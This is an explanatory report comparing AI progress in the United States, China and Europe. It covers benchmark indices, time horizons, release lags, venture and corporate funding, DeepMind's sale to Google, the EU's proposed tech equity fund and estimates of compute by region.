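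Chinese AI developers face some restrictions that European developers do not. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, while European labs can generally buy them. Chinese developers must also submit public chatbots to the authorities for a security assessment and keep the chatbots' output within political limits. American investors face legal restrictions on funding Chinese AI, but they can invest freely in AI companies in Paris or London.

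Chip shortages and strict rules have not stopped Chinese founders from setting up labs that aim at AGI, although they may slow those labs down. This weakens the argument that regulation alone explains why Europe has fewer such labs than the United States. European regulation could still be part of the reason, because Chinese rules mainly restrict what a chatbot may say, which may burden a young company less than rules that differ from country to country.

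The Emirates have money and energy, and Canada has a distinguished research tradition, but neither has produced a large lab of its own that openly pursues AGI. China combined money and researchers with founders who wanted to build AGI, and DeepSeek's founder also funded the lab.

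## How progress is measured and how far apart the regions are

The best American AI models are a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and probably half a year or more ahead of the best model from an independent European company. The ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps. Any estimate of the gaps depends on tests that developers can prepare for, that stop being useful within a few years, and that cover only the models companies choose to release.

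### Indices that combine many tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Each covers only a few skills, so analysts combine several into an index. The testing firm Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI each publish such an index, built using different methods.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four areas (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), and each area counts for a quarter of the score. In one coding test, an AI agent changes real software, and its mark depends on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. In one science test, the agent carries out research on a computer and passes only if every check on its work succeeds.

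A model's score depends on its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, led the new version with 58 at its highest effort setting. At its lowest, it scored 35 at about a tenth of the cost per task. This 23-point gap is nearly double its 12-point lead over the best Chinese model, so a comparison between countries means little unless both models run at full effort.

Epoch AI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, every model has a capability, *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the results of many models on many benchmarks, using this formula:

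$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 140 should score 39% and 25%. The ten-point difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. The choice of benchmark can make Chinese models look close to American ones or far behind them.

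Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts AI models on one scale even when they have taken different tests, so it can track progress as the tests change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. It found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason through a problem before answering.

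The Intelligence Index lacks this continuity. Globaia, a website that charts the AI race, stopped using it in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5. Artificial Analysis now compares models over time with a separate Progress Index, which uses the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's index (see Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*).

### The length of task a model can finish

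The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that links the time people need for a task to the model's chance of finishing it. The task length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, which means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long. The model itself may finish much sooner.

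Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models reach a given horizon about 4.4 months after closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The horizon of closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Epoch AI's index gives a similar result. When Epoch AI launched it, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. Mozilla found a five-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models on 1 September 2026. At that rate, the closed model would handle tasks about twice as long.

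The horizon of open-weight models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. The trends are a weak basis for a forecast, because developers who are behind can copy others' methods but would have to find their own once they caught up.

### AGI scores and counts of models

Unlike an index or a time horizon, the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues has an endpoint, 100%. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Anyone can mark another model by hand with the same tasks. However, both models in the paper are OpenAI's, so these scores cannot be used to compare regions.

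Nobody knows how long a model will take to gain the missing 43 points, because some of them are for long-term memory, which did not improve at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more overall. At that rate a model would reach 100% in early 2029, but only if long-term memory also improved.

The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, counts each country's notable models, which are roughly those that advanced the field or had wide influence. The latest edition counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, and puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). The previous edition counted 40 American, 15 Chinese and three European models for 2024.

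Like the 2020 survey of AGI projects, this count gives every entry the same weight, so it is better evidence of how many capable developers a country has than of how good its best one is. Europe's three models in 2024 suggest that it has a shortage of capable developers as well as no single leading company.

### Where the leading models stand

The Intelligence Index is the easiest place to compare the regions' current models, because Artificial Analysis ran the same tests on all of them.

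| Region | Best model | Developer | Score, version 5 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | 27 October 2026 |
| United Kingdom, with an American owner | Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 50 | 27 October 2026 |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | 27 October 2026 |
| Europe, independent companies | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 26 | Early December 2026 |

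Mistral's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, which uses a slightly revised version of the index, 5.0.2, but the revision is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between Mistral and Kimi. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Progress Index on 3 December with 368, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

When Mistral launched a preview of Large 4 on 6 October, it said that the trillion-parameter model was competitive with the strongest open-source models in the world and well ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Independent tests support the second claim better than the first. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China but trailed open models from the Chinese developers Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and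 DeepSeek.

Large 4 scored 38 in those October tests, which used an older version of the index. Its score later fell to 26 because Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder, not because the model had got worse. Large 4's 38 is also not directly comparable with the 51 that GPT-5.2 scored on version 4.0 at the start of 2026, because Artificial Analysis revised the tests between those two dates.

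### The lag in days

A gap in points does not show how long it would take to close. Analysts therefore often measure a lag in time:

$$\text{lag} = \text{model's release date} - \text{date any model first reached its score}$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this formula to open-weight models, using the Progress Index and counting from the day each model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

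Raschka also calculated how old each matching score was on 3 December. This age grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. People quote these figures as lags of about three and six months.

Mistral Large 4 scores 26, and its release date is 29 October 2026, when the weights came out. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) gives the dates of both the preview and the weights. The date a model first reached 26 is harder to find because version 5 of the index leaves out most older models. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 32, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates its release to August. At least one model had therefore passed 26 by 31 August, so Large 4 lagged by at least 59 days at release.

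| Model | Developer's country | Weights released | Earlier model at or above its level | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 4 November | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 1 December | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 29 October | GLM-5.3, probably not the first | At least 59 days | At least 94 days |

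Mistral's real lag is almost certainly longer than the minimum. GLM-5.3 scored six points more than Large 4 and was still behind the closed American models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. If GLM-5.3 was also four months behind, a closed model had reached a score of 32 by about the end of April. Large 4 would then have been about six months behind when its weights came out, and seven by early December.

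Raschka's figures for Kimi and Ergo don't quite measure regional lags either. The six-month figure for Ergo compares two American companies, Amazon and Anthropic, so it mostly reflects which models American companies choose to publish. The figure for Kimi slightly overstates China's lag because it uses the date the weights were released. Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, 56 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out.

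Most other estimates of China's lag are longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the gap, which people had put at six to nine months, was now perhaps three to five.

The lag also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag than Epoch AI's average for general ability. Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei runs a competitor of the Chinese labs, but Barry's figure is within his range.

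When the leading models improve faster than usual, a trailing country can also be fewer months behind without having narrowed the gap in ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of eight points, which would take about seven months to gain at the long-run rate of 14 points a year. The leading models were therefore probably improving faster than usual in early 2026.

### Worn-out and public tests

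Epoch AI found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues also point to contamination, where test questions get into the text that models learn from. Artificial Analysis has replaced the tests in its Intelligence Index more than once. Version 4 moved from saturated knowledge tests to business tasks, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported, and version 5 gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or answers.

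This last change made open-weight models look much weaker. The best one was three points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one. The new tests are harder as well as more private, so it is unclear how much of the wider gap is due to secrecy alone.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on eight private and nine public benchmarks, and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six on the public ones. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. This may explain the difference, because such tuning is harder when developers have never seen the questions. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, China's lag is probably longer than public tests suggest.

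On version 5's test of work in a computer terminal, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model with 67%. It did much worse on hard academic questions (37%, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5) and on scientific research tasks (34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). For an organisation trying to automate AI research, the gap on research tasks may matter more than the average gap.

### Models that stay inside the company

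Public tests measure only models that have been released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI each had internal models far stronger than any they had released, and that many of their employees doubted whether the companies could release these models safely. Raschka gives the same caveat about his lags, since a lab may have reached a score privately long before the public date.

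The effect on a lag depends on how long both sides wait:

$$\text{true lag} = \text{measured lag} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

The lag between two labs' release dates matches the true lag only if both labs wait equally long before releasing a finished model. If an American lab kept a model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab kept an equally good one for one month, a measured lag of two months would mean a true lag of five. Outsiders rarely know how long either lab waited. But Chinese labs that depend on new models to win customers have a strong reason to release them quickly, and American labs have lately had safety reasons to wait, so the true lag is probably longer than the measured one.

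According to Axios, employees were also discussing whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal. If they did, the best score by a public American model would stop rising, and Chinese and European developers would seem to catch up within months, even if their real lag was growing.

### Scores and useful work

A high score does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index, but Astra's average mark was 17 points lower. If two American models with nearly equal scores can differ that much, a small gap in scores between an American and a Chinese model is weak evidence that they are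 equally useful.

A large gap in scores may hardly matter for routine work such as sorting invoices. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A six-month lag matters more to a lab that wants its models to improve the next generation of models, because it could lose several rounds of improvement in that time.

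None of these measurements shows how far anyone is from AGI. Epoch AI's scale has no maximum, and researchers have not agreed on a time horizon that would count as general intelligence. A lag compares two developers with each other, so it can shrink or stay the same no matter how far both are from AGI.

### Regional differences that hold up

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, and private tests and unreleased models both suggest that the American lead is larger than the public scores imply. But Epoch AI assigns each model to its owner's country. Its list of record-setting models includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, released by Google DeepMind in March 2025, which would arguably count as British under the 2020 survey's rule.

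Whether Europe or China ranks second also depends on how Google DeepMind is classified. If it counts as European, Gemini 4 Argon puts Europe four points ahead of China on the Intelligence Index. If it counts as American, Europe's best model is Mistral Large 4, which scores 20 points below China's best. No other measurement problem changes the order of the regions this much.

China is months behind the United States by nearly every method, though the exact lag is uncertain and has not fallen steadily. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the lag formula to an older Artificial Analysis index and finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* uses different benchmarks and finds the smallest gap a month later, at the release of DeepSeek R1. One strong release can change the estimate by several months, so a short lag at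 any one time is poor evidence that China is about to overtake the United States.

Independent European companies are behind both countries on either version of the Intelligence Index. Mistral is offering Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The model is roughly six months behind, so it can give these businesses a fallback but not the performance of the newest American releases.

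## How the work is paid for

Companies in the United States receive at least seven times as much venture capital for AI as companies in Europe. Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. American technology companies add far more from their own profits. The difference matters most to labs that train frontier models, because they need billions of dollars before they know whether anyone will pay for the result. A European founder can now raise $1 billion without a product, but no independent European lab has yet raised $10 billion.

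### Investment by region

European AI companies raised a record $21.8 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to *State of AI in Europe* (2026), a report by the Dutch technology investor Prosus. Europe has about as many AI start-ups as the United States, but since 2023 it has received only 11% of the world's venture capital for AI, while the United States has received 77%. The remaining 12% went to China and everywhere else. That share understates China's investment in AI because venture figures exclude research that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance fund themselves, as well as the money that the hedge fund High-Flyer put into DeepSeek.

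The London venture firm Atomico found a wider gap in 2025, with $146 billion of AI investment in the United States and $14 billion in Europe, according to Capital Riesgo's *State of European Tech 2025 report*. Atomico's European total is about a third lower than Prosus's, probably because the two define an AI company differently and Atomico published before the year ended. American investment is therefore somewhere between seven and ten times Europe's. The gap is larger still for late-stage companies, those already established and growing, which raised $141 billion in the United States and $12 billion in Europe by Prosus's count.

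Funding for European start-ups rose again in 2026. In a November report, Atomico put the total for start-ups of every kind at $81 billion and warned that too much of it was going to a few companies, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN* (2026). Tech.eu's own database, *European startup funding 2026*, gives a similar total of €73 billion in equity by 25 November, plus €19 billion in loans. The ten largest rounds made up 26.5% of the capital.

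Europe's biggest start-up round of the year, €4.6 billion, went to Isomorphic Labs in London. It made up almost 40% of what European technology companies raised in November, based on the monthly total in Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026). Isomorphic Labs has an American parent and is designing drugs, not building AGI.

Three British AI companies also raised a large share of European venture investment in the second quarter. KPMG (2026) put the total at $25.6 billion, of which Isomorphic Labs, the self-driving company Wayve and Ineffable Intelligence raised $4.5 billion, or nearly 18%.

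American investment is probably even more concentrated. Rounds of at least $100 million took 87.5% of American venture money in the first half of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*). Concentration makes life harder for small start-ups, as Atomico warned, but a region needs it to finance a frontier lab.

### From the first billion to the next hundred

The funding gap between the United States and Europe is smallest for new labs started by famous researchers. The American labs Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025, roughly twice what the European labs AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised in 2026. The gap is far wider among labs that already sell models.

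| Lab | Lead country | Round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | February 2026 | $110 billion |
| Anthropic | United States | February 2026 | $30 billion |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | United States | January 2026 | $20 billion |
| Mistral AI | France | September 2026 | €3 billion (about $3.3 billion) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | United Kingdom | April 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | France | March 2026 | $1.03 billion |

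OpenAI's figure is a set of commitments. Amazon promised $50 billion, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to OpenAI, so some of their money comes back to them as sales. Even the $75 billion promised without conditions was more than twenty times Mistral's round.

Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The round was nearly twice the size of the one a year earlier and about a fifth the size of DeepSeek's second round. Mistral also borrowed $830 million to buy Nvidia chips, HumanXAI (2026) reports. Lenders expect repayment whether or not the models succeed, so debt is better suited to a company with paying customers and chips to offer as collateral than to one doing open-ended research.

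### Who can afford the losses

Even a lab with a very popular product, such as OpenAI, needs outside money. According to figures it gave shareholders, OpenAI took in $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone. Its operating loss was $7.8 billion, but it used up about $2.5 billion in cash, partly because some of its staff's pay is in shares. A company with ordinary shareholders might have cut research until sales caught up, but a lab that did so would soon have an outdated model.

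A lab without investors who can bear such losses needs a parent company with large profits from other businesses. The parents with the most to spend are the hyperscalers (the few companies that own data centres on the largest scale) and Meta, which builds data centres on a similar scale for its own use.

In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet forecast $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. The three plans total at least $490 billion, over twenty times the venture capital that European AI companies raised in 2025.

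Capital spending covers buildings and equipment, so Amazon's figure includes warehouses as well as data centres, and much of the computing power goes to ordinary cloud customers. The plans are not budgets for AGI, but a company that already owns data centres can give its lab a share of them and use the chips for other work if the research fails.

Europe's biggest companies have less reason to fund this work. The three that spend the most on research are Volkswagen, Mercedes and Bosch, while in the United States they are Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, according to the newsletter Silicon Continent. A carmaker can use AI in its factories and vehicles, but it has no search engine or cloud service through which to sell a general model to hundreds of millions of people.

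### Venture funds, pensions and stock markets

European labs therefore depend more on investors, and European investors have smaller funds. The median European venture fund raised in the first quarter of 2026 was €85 million and the largest was €387 million, according to PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026). All 37 funds together raised €3.5 billion, so financing Mistral's September round would have taken almost all their money. Venture capital equals 0.05% of economic output in Europe and 0.32% in the United States, according to Silicon Continent.

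Investors' experience may matter as well as size. According to The Decoder's *Why Europe doesn't have a trillion-dollar company*, the investor Ian Hogarth found that more than 60% of partners at Silicon Valley's top venture funds had founded companies, compared with 8% in Europe. Hogarth thinks this makes European investors more cautious. Former founders may be more willing to back a company with no sales, but they can also be more easily carried away by another founder's vision.

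Venture funds get their money from institutions such as pension funds, which in Europe invest very little in them. ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of European regulation, says in *Europe’s Innovation Lethargy Should Be a Lesson of What Not to Do* that European pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital and American ones 1.9%, about a hundred times the share. Sifted, summarising Atomico's 2025 report, gives a European share of 0.01%, or $1 billion in 2024, but says that Europe is behind the United States only "by a factor of three".

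Sifted also says that matching American levels could bring in another $210 billion over ten years. This does not fit a threefold gap, because tripling $1 billion a year would add only $20 billion in that time. The factor of three may refer to something else, such as the share of venture funds' money that comes from pensions. If the $210 billion is right, European pension funds would have to invest about twenty times as much as they do now.

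Prosus argues that European pension funds, which hold €13 trillion, could release €100 billion "overnight" by raising their allocation to 3%. But 3% of €13 trillion is €390 billion, and €100 billion is less than 0.8% of their holdings. Either sum would transform European venture capital, though only part of it would go to AI and funds would need years to invest it well. Pension funds may also have good reasons not to invest more, since they manage other people's retirement savings and European venture funds have had fewer big successes.

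Investors also need a way to get their money out, usually by selling shares on a stock market or selling the whole company. According to Capital Riesgo, technology investors worldwide realised $608 billion this way in 2025, and Europe accounted for 10% of it. PitchBook found that most European sales were takeovers and that far fewer companies were preparing to list there than in the United States.

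This leaves a lab's early investors with less money from past successes to put into the next company, and leaves the lab with fewer ways to stay independent as its costs rise. Listing on a stock exchange gives a lab access to investors who would never join a venture fund. Zhipu has listed in Hong Kong, and Anthropic has applied to list in the United States. A European lab can list in New York too, but when it needs money quickly, selling to an American company may be easiest.

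### Why DeepMind sold itself to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, when the company was just over three years old and had no product. The Decoder puts the price at around €440 million, while press reports at the time ranged from $400 million to more than $600 million. DeepMind's early money had come largely from Americans, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, because Hassabis had gone to Silicon Valley for his first round. ITIF attributes the sale to DeepMind's difficulty in raising money from cautious European investors. Hassabis has also said that Google offered computing power and freed him from fundraising.

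Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind, and Musk tried to put together a rival offer with Luke Nosek, another early investor, to stop Google from acquiring it. The founders could also have kept raising venture capital, but they chose Google, which agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use their technology for military purposes. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more independence for years afterwards, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

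In 2024 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued that DeepMind would never have survived without Google, because long-term research cost too much and the founders had been too optimistic about how soon AGI would arrive. He also said that almost all the fundamental advances in AI over the previous twelve years had come from the research labs of large companies, and few from start-ups.

DeepMind's accounts support him on the cost. In 2019, five years after the sale, it lost £477 million, its revenue came almost entirely from other parts of Alphabet, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan. Venture investment in all European companies that year came to about €42 billion, according to PitchBook. An independent DeepMind, spending at the same rate and with little to sell, would have needed more than 1% of that total to cover the year's losses.

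The later success of independent labs counts against a broader version of LeCun's argument, that only a large company can own such a lab. OpenAI began in 2015, the year after the sale, and remained independent. But donations could not pay for the computing power it needed, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. Anthropic took billions from Amazon and Google. Both labs needed money from large technology companies, as LeCun would have predicted, but they got it by selling those companies minority stakes.

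DeepMind might have done the same in 2014, though on worse terms. Nobody had yet shown that a general language model could attract hundreds of millions of users, so a company buying a small stake would have had little idea when it might earn anything. LeCun is therefore probably right that DeepMind could not have done its research alone at the time. His argument applies less well to a lab starting in 2026. His own company, AMI Labs, raised its first billion without a parent company, and it plans the kind of long-term research that he said had come from large companies.

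Hogarth instead concludes from the sale that Europe should stop selling its most valuable companies to American corporations. He points to Spotify, whose founder, Daniel Ek, turned down a multi-billion-dollar offer from Google. But Spotify had paying subscribers, so Ek could refuse and still pay his staff. A rule against foreign takeovers would have kept DeepMind British-owned, but would not have supplied the hundreds of millions of pounds a year it went on to spend.

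### Public research and American investors

If money explains Europe's shortage of AGI labs, the relevant gap is in private research spending. Public research and development is slightly higher in Europe, at about 0.74% of output compared with 0.69% in the United States, according to Silicon Continent, but private research is 1.3% of output compared with 2.4%. Five American technology companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft, spent about $202 billion on research and development in 2022, considerably more than all the EU's governments together spent in 2021.

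Public money is also spread across many fields and institutions, which makes sense if the goal is to support science as a whole. The EU's Pathfinder programme, which funds entirely new technologies, had €250 million for 2024, about a quarter of what Ineffable Intelligence raised in one round. Grants are a few million euros each, and Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, rejects 70% of the proposals it rates highly. A university group can do excellent work on such a grant but cannot train a frontier model with it. The European Future AI Initiative is a partial exception, because it will concentrate its money in one lab.

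Clemens Fuest, Jean Tirole and colleagues, cited by Silicon Continent, attribute about 60% of the gap in private research spending between the United States and Europe to the mix of industries. Carmakers and engineering firms spend a smaller share of their income on research than software companies do. Europe has less to spend on AI labs partly because it did not produce large internet companies earlier, so a full explanation also has to cover why it did not.

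Another reason for doubt is that Americans also invest in European labs, so how much Europeans themselves invest may not matter. American funds took part in funding rounds, especially those of model developers such as Mistral, that made up 55% of all the money French start-ups raised in 2025, according to The Next Web's *France’s startup scene is falling behind the US and Europe*. The figure counts the whole of each round, so the Americans' own contribution was smaller. South Korea's Samsung led Mistral's latest round, and the American firms PSG Equity and BlackRock also invested, according to Telecompaper's *Mistral raises record EUR 3 bln in Samsung-led funding round*.

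Foreign money has made it easier to start an AGI lab in Europe than it was in 2010, but it has not closed the funding gap with the United States for larger companies. Prosus found that more than half of Europe's late-stage capital comes from abroad, yet European AI companies still raise less than a tenth of what American ones do at that stage. Foreign investors can also influence what later happens to a company. DeepMind, which had American backers from the start, was later sold to an American company.

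Investment totals cannot show whether Europe has too little money or too few labs that investors want to fund. LeCun's and Silver's first funding rounds suggest that capital is available for the right founder. Mistral's position is more consistent with a shortage of money, because it has customers and working models but still raises a small fraction of what Anthropic does. But Mensch has never promised investors AGI, and Mistral's models are about half a year behind the frontier, so investors' lower expectations may be the reason it raises less.

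### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

On 25 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund as part of its Quantum Act to fill the gap in large investments. The fund would buy shares in European companies in AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said, "No company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*).

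Existing EU schemes are too small to fund a frontier lab. The European Innovation Council invests up to €30 million in a company and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The Scaleup fund, which the Swedish private equity firm EQT manages, became a legal entity only in August 2026 and has a target of €5 billion (European Commission, 2026). A month later it co-led Mistral's €3 billion round, of which its usual limit would have covered a tenth (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

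Most of the new fund's €50 billion would have to come from private investors. According to *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026), the Commission hopes for six private euros for every public one, which leaves a public share of about €7 billion. The Quantum Act sets aside no fixed budget even for the public share. Starting by 2028, the public money would come from EU programmes, member states and the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. The night after the announcement, the 27 governments failed to agree on the EU budget that is supposed to supply part of it.

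Gupta expects the fund to be smaller and arrive later than announced, because the EU has often missed targets that depended on other people's money. Its 2018 plan called for €20 billion a year of public and private investment in AI, but the Commission's monitoring service estimated €7.9–9 billion for 2019. The EU did better when it bought things directly, such as its public supercomputers. The new fund may attract private investors more easily than the 2018 plan did, because it would buy shares on the same terms as they do rather than only set a target. Mistral's September funding round, which combined public and private money, is an encouraging example.

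Even at full size, the EU's planned €50 billion fund would be worth about half of OpenAI's February 2026 round, and it would have to cover AI, quantum computing, chips and space over several years. The €7 billion of public money would pay for slightly more than two rounds the size of Mistral's. Europe's wider technological independence would require an estimated €500 billion of investment (Kitson, 2026, *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*).

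That could keep one or two European labs independent for a few years, if their costs were closer to Mistral's than to OpenAI's. It might not produce a lab that aims at AGI, because the Commission wants companies that make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese technology, and Mistral already does that. On 3 December the Commission was still setting up the fund, Hürriyet Daily News reported.

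## Computing power, chips and electricity

Frontier labs spend much of the money they raise on compute, the computing power they need to train and run their models. About 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe probably has about 5%. But a lab in Paris can rent chips in Texas, so Europe's small share may be as much a result of having few large labs as a cause of it.

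### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while they train a model. Four numbers give an estimate:

$$\text{compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{operations per second} \times \text{share of capacity used} \times \text{seconds}$$

The share used is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and some of them fail. Suppose a lab trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

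$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

This is about thirty times the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. A lab with a quarter of the chips could do the same training in 360 days, but by then its rivals might have released two or three newer models.

Public computers are to provide the European Future AI Initiative with 100 million GPU-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running all year. The 90-day example takes 216 million GPU-hours, more than two years of the initiative's allocation.

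A GPU-hour on an old chip provides less computing than one on a new chip, so analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 as about 2.5 H100s each and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76. If the initiative got only B200s, its 11,400 chips would equal about 28,500 H100s. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's highest specified speed for 8-bit numbers, and warns that real performance depends on the work the chip is doing.

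### Compute by country

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go. Epoch AI combines these records with data on China's own production. The American share of new compute has been rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taiwanese site Yam News reported. China had about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because it relies more on less powerful chips.

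Other estimates measure different things:

| What the estimate measures | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute obtained since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | No figure |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Germany and France "marginal" |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, 2026 | No figure | About 11% | About 5% |
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | About 50% | About 22% | About 13%, with the Middle East and Africa |

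The second row comes from Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters. The last row comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts (GW), Chinese capacity at more than 24 GW, and that of Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about 14 GW. The comparison suggests that Europe is short of AI chips in particular. It has plenty of ordinary data centres for websites, banks and company records, but far fewer for training large models.

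The 5% for Europe is the least certain figure in the table. It is an assumption in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, and is based partly on a database of publicly known European AI sites of 10 megawatts (MW) or more. *Compute Forecast* projects that these sites will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. It also puts world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of the year, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the world would have about 66 GW by the end of the year and Europe's 2 GW would be only 3% of it, so 5% may be too high.

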